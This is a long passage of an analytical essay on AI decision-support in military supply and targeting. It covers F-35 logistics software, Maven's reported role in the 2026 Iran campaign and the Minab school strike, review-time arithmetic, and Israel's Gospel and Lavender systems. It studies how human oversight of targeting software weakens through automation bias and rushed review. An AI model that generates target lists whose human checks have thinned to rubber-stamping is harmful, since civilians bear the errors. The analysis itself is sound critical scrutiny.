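Which unit can be left short of supplies depends on the purpose of the operation, which is the commander's job to set. A supply officer or contractor who chooses the program's objective makes part of the commander's decision, perhaps without realising it.

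The managers of the F-35, a fighter that three American services fly, face a similar choice over spare parts. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) reports that the programme office wants 80 per cent of the fleet able to fly at least one of its missions by 2030, and 65 per cent able to fly all of them. Air Force officials want 80 per cent able to fly all of them. If each grounded jet needed one part to fly one kind of mission and three parts to fly every kind, six parts could make six jets available for one kind of mission or two jets available for every kind. Software that maximised the number of jets able to fly at least one mission would always choose the six. The choice of measure matters in practice because the office plans to revise its rules for allocating parts. From 2020 to 2023, the office paid contractors incentive fees for performance that did not match the services' requirements.

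### When the F-35's records were wrong

The F-35 also shows how unreliable data can make users distrust logistics software. Its Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS) combines more than 65 applications for maintenance, supply, mission planning and other tasks. For GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2020), auditors interviewed pilots, mechanics and supply staff at five American bases. Users at all five thought ALIS had become faster, but they still didn't trust its data.

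Many F-35 parts have an electronic record of their history and remaining life. Under the programme's rules, a jet may fly only if ALIS holds a record for every such part. When a record was missing or corrupt, ALIS signalled that the jet should stay on the ground, often even though mechanics knew the part was sound and correctly fitted. One base had up to 400 problems with records in a week. At another, the Pentagon's inspector general found that 213 of 263 spare parts delivered in June 2018 arrived without records.

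Mechanics coped by keeping their own spreadsheets. Users at one base estimated that this took 5,000 to 10,000 hours a year, roughly the full-time work of three to five people. Squadron leaders also let jets fly when the system listed them as unfit to fly, and users at one base said jets commonly flew this way with more than 20 faulty or missing records. One commander generally required his mechanics to fix the data first, but said that in wartime his squadron would fly anyway and accept the risk.

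Ignoring an ALIS alert can be calibrated reliance rather than algorithm aversion, because a mechanic who has inspected the part knows something that ALIS does not record. But a part with a missing record may also be nearly worn out, which an inspection might not reveal. Users told GAO that squadrons that kept dismissing false alerts could eventually ignore a real one, and that someone could overlook a critical item in a spreadsheet.

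The workarounds also made it hard to tell how much ALIS hurt readiness. Three bases reported losing between 0.5 and 9 per cent of possible flight hours to ALIS problems. Two of them said their figures left out jets that commanders had flown even though ALIS listed them as unfit to fly. Elsewhere, staff recorded groundings caused by ALIS as supply or maintenance problems. Across the fleet, jets could fly at least one of their missions 59.5 per cent of the time, against a target of 75 per cent. GAO had earlier blamed low readiness largely on shortages of spare parts, and it could not say whether ALIS had a notable effect. A general could not have told from the readiness figures how often squadron leaders had overruled the software to achieve them.

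### ODIN and the state of prediction

The Pentagon has been replacing ALIS with the Operational Data Integrated Network (ODIN) since January 2020. Defense Daily reported that the programme had installed the first 14 sets of ODIN hardware by January 2022. The transition was still under way in February 2026, when *Lockheed Martin to handle logistics and mission planning software for F-35* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026) described a $47.6 million order that included work on it.

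GAO recommended in 2014 that the Pentagon set performance measures for ALIS. In April 2026 the Pentagon documented such measures for ODIN, including the software's effect on how many jets can fly, and GAO closed its recommendations. This is an improvement because officials can now find out whether the software helps, but the existence of these measures is not evidence that it does.

New hardware will not correct bad records either. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, the Pentagon testing office's review of fiscal year 2025, reports that pilots sometimes have to reset the jet's mission systems in flight. ALIS cannot log these resets automatically, and pilots have tended not to report them all, so the reliability figures are misleading. A program that learned to predict failures from those figures would rate the systems as more dependable than they are. The office wants ODIN to record resets automatically.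 It also wants the programme to fix security faults in ALIS before moving the old software onto ODIN.

Prediction of parts demand was no further along. Programme officials told GAO that mechanics had waited until parts ran out before ordering more, although data were available to predict the best time to order. The programme had also underestimated how many spares the fleet would need. From 2021 to 2025, the share of time that jets could fly at least one mission fell from 67 to 44 per cent. Slow repairs, corrosion and new jets that arrived without working software all contributed, so better forecasts alone would not have prevented the decline. The Pentagon also does not know how many F-35 parts it has bought or where they all are, so even with a perfect forecast of demand it could buy parts it already owns.

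### The case for uses beyond targeting

Despite this record, *Beyond Targeting*, a CSET paper by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), argues that armed forces should use decision support for far more than choosing targets. It starts from the Maven Smart System, which has helped artillery units find and attack targets faster. The units will therefore run out of ammunition sooner unless resupply speeds up too.

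To resupply ammunition, staffs currently forecast demand, collect reports of what each unit has left, draft an order, and plan the delivery. Much of this happens by email, telephone and spreadsheet, and the units' reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose extending Maven, which already holds the planned targets, with live figures for stocks, trucks and roads. Maven could then keep a draft order up to date for the commander to approve, and produce a delivery plan in minutes. Staffs could use the time saved to react faster or to examine more alternatives.

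Their second example is the planning of air attacks. Joint doctrine allows 72 hours from a commander's guidance to the start of the missions. One of the two saw this delay frustrate General Tommy Franks during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The target list closes 36 hours before the missions begin. Adding a target later means taking aircraft from another mission, which changes the plans for refuelling, escorts and radio frequencies. They think software could cut the scheduling step from 12 to 18 hours down to a few hours, while experienced people would still match weapons to targets.

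Neither system exists, so the benefits are only estimates. The examples also fall short of the title, since one system would supply artillery with shells and the other would schedule bombing. The argument would be easier to judge on a task such as distributing medical supplies, where faster work would not directly increase the number of strikes.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco rely heavily on a comparison with FedEx, UPS and Amazon, whose programs schedule huge numbers of daily deliveries. They accept that UPS does not deliver under fire, but they consider the mathematics the same. A more important difference is that a parcel firm normally expects to deliver every parcel, so its program mainly has to work out the delivery order and the cost. A headquarters that is short of trucks has to choose which unit goes without. The same algorithm can solve both problems, but the firm's managers already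 broadly agree on what it should maximise.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco are more convincing when they identify data, rather than software, as the main obstacle. In one of their examples, a target requires four missiles, and a squadron has two pilots and two jets that can each carry two. A program cannot determine whether the pilots are qualified to use the missile unless the squadron has shared its training records. ALIS had the same weakness, since its users could not rely on the records it checked. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also warn that officers may check information less carefully because they assume the system has already checked it.

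### Whether supply errors are easier to catch

Logistics might seem a safer use for such software than targeting. An officer who doubts the ammunition figure can send someone to count the shells, and a truck on the wrong road can turn round, but nobody can undo a strike on the wrong house. Parts also fail often enough for an army to compare thousands of predictions with what happened.

But some supply errors are much easier to notice than others. When ALIS grounded a sound jet, mechanics could see the mistake that day. If a record wrongly shows that a worn part has 200 hours of life left, nobody has a reason to complain until the part fails. Correct predictions are also hard to confirm, because once mechanics have replaced a gearbox, the army learns whether it was about to fail only if somebody examines it. And if unit B runs out of ammunition and retreats, its commander may blame the enemy's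 attacks on the road and never learn that the program sent only 11 tonnes.

Supply errors are usually easier to reverse than strikes, but less so once a battle has started, because reversing them takes spare time and stock. Trucks can make up for a bad delivery if the attack is three days away, but not if it began an hour ago. The F-35 programme's underestimate of spare parts is taking far longer to correct. Its recovery plan runs to 2031 and needs about $13.7 billion more than the services had planned to spend, over half of it for parts and repair materials.

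### Plans that a forecast rules out

A forecast can also remove an option before the commander knows it existed. Suppose the dawn tank attack on the bridge needs 320 tonnes of fuel. The supply program forecasts that 340 tonnes will arrive in time, with a standard deviation of 40. If the errors follow a bell curve, there is about a 69 per cent chance that enough fuel will arrive in time.

Supply officers dislike promising fuel that may not come, so suppose the supply program reports only 289 tonnes, the amount it calculates has a 90 per cent chance of arriving. The planning program treats 289 as a fixed limit and discards the tank attack. The commander then receives a ranked list of infantry crossings, which doesn't show that the tanks had about a two in three chance of getting enough fuel. The commander might have accepted that risk, borrowed fuel from a neighbouring division or delayed the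 attack by six hours.

Safety margins can also accumulate as figures pass between headquarters. If a battalion, a brigade and a division each add 10 per cent to the fuel requirement, a plan that needs 260 tonnes appears to need 346. Each addition is sensible alone, but together they rule out the plan even if the full 340 tonnes arrive.

When a supply officer rejects a plan in a meeting, the commander can ask how large the shortfall is and what would close it. Software could let the commander ask the same questions by listing the plans that narrowly break a limit, along with the limit each one breaks. This would give busy officers more to read, so the commander would have to decide how narrowly a plan must miss to be listed. With a cut-off of 15 per cent, the tank attack would be listed as 31 tonnes short of the cautious forecast, and the commander could ask the supply staff where to find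 them.

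## Faster targeting and the time left for human review

A division preparing to cross a river may first have to silence the artillery that covers the bridge. Staff take each gun through the targeting cycle, and software now does some of the steps in seconds. Other steps take about as long as before because they depend on fresh information or human judgement.

### The steps that get shorter

Software saves the most time in searching. An analyst might need all night to go through drone video of the far bank, while a program can take only minutes to mark everything that looks like a gun barrel. A program can also compare a new sighting with old reports to work out whether there are two howitzers or one that moved. Choosing a weapon largely means checking which batteries are in range and what ammunition they have left. The paperwork is mostly copying coordinates and other details that the headquarters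 already has.

Verification is harder to speed up. If an image shows what may be a howitzer in a barn, someone has to confirm that it is one and that no family has moved into the farmhouse next door since the image was taken. A program can retrieve the image in a second, but if it is out of date, a drone may have to fly over the farm again. A lawyer then has to decide whether the attack would be lawful. The commander has to judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and an estimate of how many people will be in the farmhouse doesn't settle that.

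Suppose software can do *T*ₘ minutes of the work on each target *k* times faster, while people still spend *T*ₕ minutes on the rest. The total time is then:

$$T=\frac{T_m}{k}+T_h$$

If searching, matching and paperwork take 120 minutes per target, and human verification and review take 30, each target takes 150 minutes. Software that does the first three tasks 60 times faster cuts the total to 32 minutes. The human share of that time rises from 20 to 94 per cent. A commander who wants to go even faster can save at most two more minutes without shortening the verification and review.

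### What Maven does at each step

The Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon, is the main American example. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco trace its use in targeting to an August 2020 experiment by the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps that did not go especially well. By 2025 Maven had 20,000 active users, and by early 2026 every US combatant command, the top level of operational headquarters, had licences for it. Its best-known selling point is that a team of 20 did targeting work that took 2,000 people in 2003.

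Most accounts of what Maven does in war come from journalists with unnamed sources. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026), Maven merges satellite, drone, radar and signals data, classifies targets, recommends weapons and assembles strike packages. The Decoder, drawing on the Guardian and the Washington Post, adds that it issues coordinates, ranks targets by importance, and factors stockpiles and past results into its weapon recommendations. *US uses AI to identify targets in preparation for operation against Iran*, a report by the Russian state agency TASS, cites the Post for the claim that the AI tools also evaluate strikes afterwards.

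| Step | What Maven reportedly does | What people still have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Find and identify | Merges data and labels objects | Whether the label is right and up to date |
| Nominate and rank | Suggests targets, with coordinates and priorities | Whether hitting the target serves the operation |
| Choose a weapon | Recommends one from stocks and past results | Whether another weapon or hour would spare civilians |
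| Legal review | Drafts or checks a legal justification | Whether the attack is lawful |
| Approve and attack | Assembles the strike package | Whether to go ahead |
| Assess | Evaluates the strike | Who died, and whether the target was what the file said |

Faster labelling can add to the reviewers' work. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts, according to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Military Times. Its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather. Newer versions may do much better, but at 60 per cent accuracy reviewers would have to find 40 mistakes in every 100 labels.

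Accounts of the legal step conflict. Military Times reports that a language model drafts a legal justification for each strike, while The Decoder describes automated reasoning that evaluates the legal grounds. The difference matters because a justification collects the reasons in favour of an attack. A lawyer who first reads a fluent justification may never look for the reasons against, much as a staff that first sees a machine's plan may not ask whether to cross upstream.

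### Ten reviewers and eighty targets

Suppose the division has ten reviewers, and each needs 10 minutes to check a target properly. Together they can check 60 an hour. If λ targets arrive each hour, *R* reviewers work on them and each check takes *t* minutes, the backlog changes by:

$$\text{growth per hour}=\lambda-\frac{60R}{t}$$

When the software sends 80 targets an hour and reviewers can check 60, the backlog grows by 20 an hour. After a 12-hour shift, 240 targets are waiting, so a new one will wait four hours for review. In that time, a howitzer may move, and so may civilians nearby.

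The division can add reviewers, accept fewer targets or weaken the check. It would need 14 reviewers to keep up, and people who can read imagery or apply the law of war take years to train. Accepting only 60 targets an hour means not attacking some guns. Weakening the check means spending 7.5 minutes on each target, since ten reviewers have 600 minutes each hour to divide among 80 targets. That last choice is the easiest to drift into, because each reviewer can shorten the check without anybody approving a change in policy.

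Cutting each review from 10 minutes to 7.5 so that a headquarters can process a third more targets could more than double the number of mistakes it misses. Suppose one target in 50 is a mistake, and a reviewer who keeps looking finds it after five minutes on average, with the same chance of finding it in any given minute. The chance of missing it after *t* minutes is then $e^{-t/5}$, which is 14 per cent for the full check and 22 per cent for the shorter one. About 0.16 mistakes an hour get through at 60 targets an hour with the full check, and about 0.36 at 80 targets an hour with the shorter one.

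A sensible commander would shorten some checks more than others. The reviewers could spend 5 minutes on each of 60 targets in open country and 15 minutes on each of 20 near houses, for a total of 600 minutes. This works only if the file correctly describes what is nearby, because a school that the database lists as a barracks would get only the 5-minute check.

### Thirty-eight days in Iran

The United States and Israel began a war against Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said the effort was nearly double the scale of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. He put the total at 5,500 targets by 11 March and, according to JNS (2026), 8,000 after three weeks.

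Cooper (2026), in *Statement from Adm. Brad Cooper Before the House Committee on Armed Services*, later reported more than 13,500 strikes and 10,200 sorties over 38 days of major combat, an average of about 355 strikes a day. Strikes and targets are different units, but the first day was plainly far busier than most.

Cooper gave software some of the credit. In a video statement reproduced in DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026), he said that AI tools could finish in seconds some work that once took hours or even days. He also said that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. Both statements can be true, but they don't show how long a human decision took. Cooper didn't name the processes or the software, though he was talking about sifting data, where a gain of that size is easiest to believe.

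War on the Rocks calculates that a thousand strikes in 24 hours leave roughly 86 seconds for each targeting decision. This assumes that one person decides one target at a time. Ten people working in parallel around the clock would have more than 14 minutes for each. Staffs can also review fixed targets before a war starts, and they had to prepare many of the first day's targets in advance. The 86-second figure describes the pace of the attack, and no official has published how much time reviewers actually spent.

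The reports about a language model concern Anthropic's Claude. *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (The News International, 2026) relays a Washington Post account in which three people familiar with Maven said that Claude was embedded in it and that the system helped to prioritise targets. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and simulated battles. The reported use came just after the government had ordered its agencies to stop using Claude, in a dispute over the terms of its use.

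The model was in use according to all these accounts, but its influence is unclear from them. "Target identification" could mean either summarising 50 reports about an airfield or proposing the airfield as a target. According to Amnesty International USA, Anthropic's chief executive told Bloomberg that he did not know whether or how the military had used the software to select targets in Iran.

### The school at Minab

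On the first morning of the war, American missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood on land that was once part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Washington has not publicly accepted responsibility. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, cites officials who said Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the strike was American.

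Iranian authorities first reported at least 175 deaths (Human Rights Watch, 2026), and Military Times reported at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials. Later counts are lower. In April, the prosecutor in Minab gave a final toll of 156, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and seven parents, according to *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026). Of those pupils, 73 were boys, although many reports call the school a girls' school. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties and tried to identify each victim by name, recorded at least 157 dead and 95 wounded. Bloomberg reported more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children.

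Even the later counts may change. The Associated Press (2026) reported in July that there was still no complete list of the dead and that the number of munitions that hit the school was unknown. Bloomberg's sources said that two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school.

The first explanation to emerge was a preliminary finding, reported by the New York Times in March, that Central Command officers had built the target coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (summarised by Human Rights Watch). The Washington Post learned that the school was on a target list, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company and had no inside knowledge of the strike, told Military Times early on that he thought the main problem was how close the school was to a military site. The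 target list counts against that guess, because it suggests the missiles hit what planners aimed at.

Evidence of the change had been available for years. Satellite pictures show walls and entrances separating the school from the base by 2017, and a football pitch and play markings in 2018. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* describes the school's website, which had photographs of its pupils. An American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them, but in a system that was not connected to the main database used for targeting.

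In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry told Bloomberg that the White House wanted an overwhelming first blow, which shortened the time for finalising targets. The school, still filed as a Revolutionary Guard facility, went into Maven with other candidates and was among the targets it recommended for the first day. Staff used Maven to do much of the list preparation in several minutes instead of hours. Some relied on it too much, the officials said, and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials could not explain why staff expected this.

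Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both sides have a motive to shift blame, since an officer under investigation might prefer to blame a program and a contractor would rather blame the data.

None of this officially confirms that AI played a part. In September Arab News noted that the United States had not disclosed whether it used AI in the strike. In October The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that officials planned to hold the Pentagon's report until after the November elections at the earliest, although the inquiry had been nearly complete for months. On 23 October, EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) still described AI's role as unresolved.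 The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026) rightly stresses that nothing reported so far shows an AI system deciding on its own to attack a school.

### What a longer check could have found

If the officials' account is right, Minab involved a kind of automation bias that West Point's aircraft task could not detect. Staff apparently assumed the file was sound because Maven had not flagged a problem. This error of omission can occur without the software malfunctioning or even making a recommendation.

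More time alone might not have prevented it. A reviewer who spent an hour on the database entry would still have seen the same wrong classification. In terms of the earlier calculation, more time lowers the chance of missing the mistake only if the reviewer is checking a source that reveals it.

Adding stages to the review has the same weakness. Under American doctrine, a target passes through intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. If each of these six stages independently caught half of all mistakes, only one mistake in 64 would get through. But if all six rely on the same database entry, they may all miss the same mistake, and the review can be little better than a single check.

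A short check against recent satellite pictures and an online search for the place would probably have worked. If this takes 10 minutes per target, checking a thousand targets would take about 167 hours of work, or roughly two eight-hour days for ten people.

Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, Bloomberg's sources said, after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut such staff across the Pentagon by roughly 90 per cent. Nobody from the team reviewed the school, which the sources attributed partly to the cuts and partly to a decision to leave the team out of planning. The team's reviews were routine but not mandatory. They involve more than a 10-minute search, because reviewers also map the civilian surroundings and design less dangerous ways to strike, so a full review of every target would have taken much longer. It is unclear whether a review would have flagged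 the school, but the school had a website, so the necessary information was probably available.

Wes Bryant, a former adviser on targeting and civilian harm at the Pentagon, told The Intercept (2026) that the strike was a "failure in fundamental targeting doctrine and standards". United Nations investigators concluded in September that the United States had not done everything feasible to establish that the building was a military target, and found reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime.

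After the strike, Palantir added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. Software may therefore shorten part of verification, and a program that compares a record's date with newer images seems worth having. But the feature still can't read notes in systems it isn't connected to, and nobody has published how many bad targets it misses. Staff who expected Maven to catch outdated data before it had this feature will expect it even more now.

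### The case for speed

Some targets, such as a missile launcher that has just fired, may drive off within the hour, so a long check may end after they have gone. Suppose launchers stay in place for 30 minutes on average and are equally likely to leave at any moment. About 28 per cent would leave during a 10-minute check and 22 per cent during a 7.5-minute check, so the shorter check would catch about six more launchers in every hundred. Under the error rates assumed earlier, it would also let through about 0.18 more mistakes per hundred targets, or one extra mistaken attack for roughly every 35 extra launchers.

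A commander whose soldiers are under fire from those launchers might reasonably accept that trade. For a fixed building like the school, which had stood in the same place for years, a shorter check brings the same extra mistakes but doesn't help to hit the target, because the building can't move away during a longer check.

A better argument for attacking some fixed targets quickly is that American planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, which required hitting many places at once. But planners can spend weeks checking a thousand targets and still strike them all on the same morning. According to the officials, the problem at Minab was that a demand in the final days left too little time for those checks.

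On 1 March an Iranian drone killed six US Army reservists at a command post in Kuwait. According to the Army's investigation, described in CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*, the opening Iranian barrage was the most intense sustained air attack on American forces since the Second World War. By 10 March, Iranian drone attacks had fallen by 83 per cent and ballistic missile attacks by 90 per cent, according to General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. If faster targeting destroyed launchers that would otherwise have fired, it saved lives, probably including those of civilians in the cities Iran was attacking.

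The share of the decline that came from software is unknown. Iran had already fired more than 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles in the early days, so its stocks were shrinking anyway. The United States had also assembled a very large force, which would have hit many targets even with older planning tools. Cooper told Congress that shared air defence was the primary reason Iran's salvos did less damage than Iran intended.

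Supporters of decision-support software also expect it to free time for judgement. In the earlier example, the software saves 118 minutes per target. A headquarters could keep its old pace and spend 148 minutes reviewing each target instead of 30, or it could keep the 30-minute review and process almost five times as many targets in the same total hours. Which happens depends on the commander's orders. In the days before the attack on Iran, the order was for more targets in less time.

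Even a commander who chose the longer review might not have the staff for it, because a program that saves video analysts a night's work doesn't give lawyers any more time. The headquarters would have to retrain some analysts as reviewers, or use the savings to hire more lawyers, before the faster search could improve the review.

War on the Rocks argues for also using AI to review targets, for instance as a standing critic that tests each proposed target against legal, ethical and strategic objections. It concedes that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved. A critic that relied on the same database as the targeting system would also have approved the school as a target.

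### Timing the reviewers

Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Whether it is enough depends partly on how reviewers spend their time, which an armed force could measure. For each target, it would need to record how long each reviewer worked on the file, which sources the reviewer opened, how many targets were waiting, and what the reviewer decided. It would also need to separate buildings from moving targets.

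Approval times alone would be a misleading measure of human review. The 20-second approvals that journalists reported for Israel's Lavender system would be a small part of the review if analysts had already spent an hour on each name, but all of it if nobody had looked at the names before. The useful measure is the total human time per target, across every stage, before and after the software was introduced. An increase would give some support to the claim that the software frees time for review. If time per target fell while the number of targets rose, the headquarters used the time it saved to process more targets.

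Longer reviews are worthwhile only if they catch more mistakes, so the force also needs to know what reviewers miss. Exercise organisers could plant targets with known faults, such as a clinic that the database lists as a radio station, and vary how fast the files arrive. They would need about 82 planted faults at each pace to detect a fall from 80 to 60 per cent in the share caught, by the usual statistical standards.

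If reviewers caught the same share of faults as the pace rose, the result would support the advocates of speed, while a falling share would show how much haste weakens review. If they missed most faults even with an hour for each file, the remedy would be better data and access to outside sources, since slowing the campaign would do little good. The organisers should also include some launchers and count how many drive away before the reviewers finish checking.

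## Longer target lists and the restraint of force

Reviewers can check only the targets that reach them. When software scores people or buildings, the number of targets depends on a setting that someone in the headquarters chose.

### From a score to a list

Suppose an army wants to find 30,000 fighters among the 1,000,000 adults in a territory. Analysts give a program records of known fighters, such as their phone contacts, addresses and movements. The program learns which features these fighters share, then scores every adult from 1 to 100 for resemblance to them. To turn the scores into a target list, somebody must choose a threshold, and everyone above it goes on the list.

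At one threshold, the program finds 90 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. Since 970,000 of the adults are not fighters, that 1 per cent comes to 9,700 people. The list also contains 27,000 fighters, so about 26 per cent of its 36,700 names are wrong.

Let *F* be the number of fighters and *C* the number of other adults. If a share *h* of the fighters and a share *f* of the others score above the threshold, then:

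$$\text{length of list}=Fh+Cf\qquad\text{share wrong}=\frac{Cf}{Fh+Cf}$$

Lowering the threshold raises both *h* and *f*. With plausible figures for one program at three settings, the list changes as follows.

| Threshold | Fighters found | Others wrongly flagged | Names on the list | Share who are not fighters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 0.1% | 21,970 | 4% |
| Middle | 90% | 1% | 36,700 | 26% |
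| Low | 96% | 3% | 57,900 | 50% |

The last people added to the list are much less likely to be fighters than the average person on it. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one adds 21,200 people, of whom only 1,800 are fighters, so the army lists about 11 other people for each extra fighter. The army has learned nothing new about any of them, and they had the same scores the day before, when it did not consider them targets.

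An army can also lengthen the list by widening its definition of a fighter. If analysts include police officers in the training records, the program will flag people who communicate like police officers. An audit that used the same wide definition would count a listed police officer as correct, so the program's measured accuracy might not fall.

### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Most public information about Israel's targeting software comes from anonymous officers and the military's statements. According to Sylvia (2025), Gospel helps build files on fixed targets such as buildings, and Lavender helps build files on people.

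The best-known figure for Gospel's speed comes from Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* (November 2023) quotes him as saying that Israel used to create 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the machine produced 100 a day during the war of May 2021. That would be a 730-fold increase, but he was probably comparing slow peacetime work with wartime output, or counting only one kind of target. The same investigation reports that Israel struck at least 5,266 targets in Gaza in 2014, which would have taken about a century to create at 50 a year. A more believable measure comes from a former military leader, who told The Washington Post that image recognition cut a week's work to 30 minutes, an 80-fold speedup if the week is 40 hours.

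+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) cites six Israeli intelligence officers, who said that Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 and, at its peak, marked 37,000 people as suspected militants. About two weeks into the war that began in October 2023, staff checked several hundred names by hand and found 90 per cent correct. The army then let officers adopt the list without examining the intelligence behind it. An officer identified as B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, to confirm that the target was a man.

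Checking for a male voice can remove only women from the list. In the invented example, if half of the 9,700 wrongly listed people were women, 15 per cent of those left on the list would still not be fighters. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man, which this check can't detect.

The 90 per cent figure is the share of names on the list that were right, not the share of fighters found, as in the example. If it held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked. A sample of 300 would put the number between about 2,500 and 5,000. But the test used one threshold and one definition of a Hamas operative, and B. said that both changed. When targets ran short, "we attacked at a lower threshold". At times a broader definition also covered police officers and civil defence workers. The earlier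 test is weak evidence for the accuracy of the names added by these changes.

The length of the list is a reason to doubt it. Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza, but a list of 37,000 that was 90 per cent correct would contain 33,300 real militants. Members of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group that Lavender also covered, might make up the difference. If they do not, either the list was less accurate than the sample suggested or the definition of a militant had broadened.

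The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this account. They told the Guardian that they use no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. They described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The IDF (2024) also object that the press relied on unidentified sources for the claim that Gospel and Lavender select targets autonomously. The officers who spoke to the magazine instead claimed that people approved the names with hardly any checking.

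The military's denial that it uses prediction is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University. The head of the data science centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a system that rated people by their resemblance to known militants, according to +972 Magazine, which obtained footage and slides. He also said that people set the threshold. The military might reply that this was a different system, or one it no longer uses. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, judges that Israel used the tools more for speed than accuracy, but accepts that outsiders cannot fully verify the reports without access to the systems.

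### How much proof commanders required

The Post's investigation, published in December 2024, drew on more than a dozen people familiar with the systems. It found that analysts took between three minutes and five hours to check a recommended target, which complicates the account of 20-second approvals. But two of the sources said that at the start of the war the army began requiring only one piece of human intelligence, instead of two, to confirm a Lavender prediction. A soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without any corroboration.

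Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin interpret this reporting as pointing to the levels of confidence that commanders accepted, rather than hasty operators, as the cause. The invented list of 36,700 names shows how much such a rule can matter. Suppose a human source confirms 90 per cent of the fighters but also wrongly confirms 20 per cent of the others, and that sources err independently.

| Sources required | Fighters approved | Others approved | Share who are not fighters |
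|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 21,870 | 388 | 2% |
| One | 24,300 | 1,940 | 7% |
| None | 27,000 | 9,700 | 26% |

Each time commanders require one fewer source, the number of people wrongly approved as targets is multiplied by five, even if every analyst follows the procedure perfectly. A slow, conscientious analyst under the one-source rule still wrongly approves 1,940 people. The table may overstate the benefit of a second source, because two informants can repeat the same rumour.

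Based on the Post's account, both operators and commanders could have been at fault, at different times or in different units. One person familiar with the work said that cutting it by half was acceptable in a war, but that people "sometimes cut all the work". Another said that at certain times the rules themselves required only that the target be male.

### What the civilian limits did

Rules of engagement are the orders on when troops may use force. These rules, rather than the list of targets, largely determine where an army attacks the people on the list, what bombs it uses, and how many bystanders it is willing to kill. According to the officers who spoke to +972 Magazine, Israel loosened its rules after Hamas-led attackers killed about 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023. Every member of Hamas's armed wing became a target for assassination, whatever his rank. The army bombed junior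 members at home, usually at night, and three officers said it used only unguided bombs for this, to save expensive bombs. One officer said he and his colleagues were allowed to kill up to 15 civilians with each junior member, and another put the limit at 20.

Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the military, told The Washington Post that the acceptable ratio in 2014 was one civilian for one high-level militant. The IDF say that their policy on who is a lawful target did not change during the war, and that they assess expected civilian harm separately for each strike.

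B. said that after the first week, commanders cut the limit on civilian deaths per strike from 15 to five. This made it very hard to attack, he said, because officers could not bomb a house when the whole family was home. Commanders later raised the limit again. If he is right, officers with the same software and plenty of names could bomb far fewer homes under the lower limit.

But the software probably influenced the choice to attack homes. Officers told the magazine that a man was easier to find at home than anywhere else, partly because tracking programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?", alerted them when he arrived. One officer said he added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. Such decisions had once required long work on each person, but a relatively junior officer could now make them for a thousand people in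 a day.

Lowering the threshold for listing people as targets can also increase total civilian deaths without breaching a limit on deaths per strike. In the invented example, about one in 12 of the people the low threshold adds is a fighter. If the army bombs all their homes and each strike kills five relatives, it kills about 59 relatives and 11 wrongly listed people for each extra fighter. Every file would still show five expected civilian deaths, well within a limit of 15.

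### What the law permits and what armies can do

Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, have a concern that would remain even if every name on the list were correct and officers did not defer to machines. Shereshevsky's experiment with Israeli personnel found no sign of such deference.

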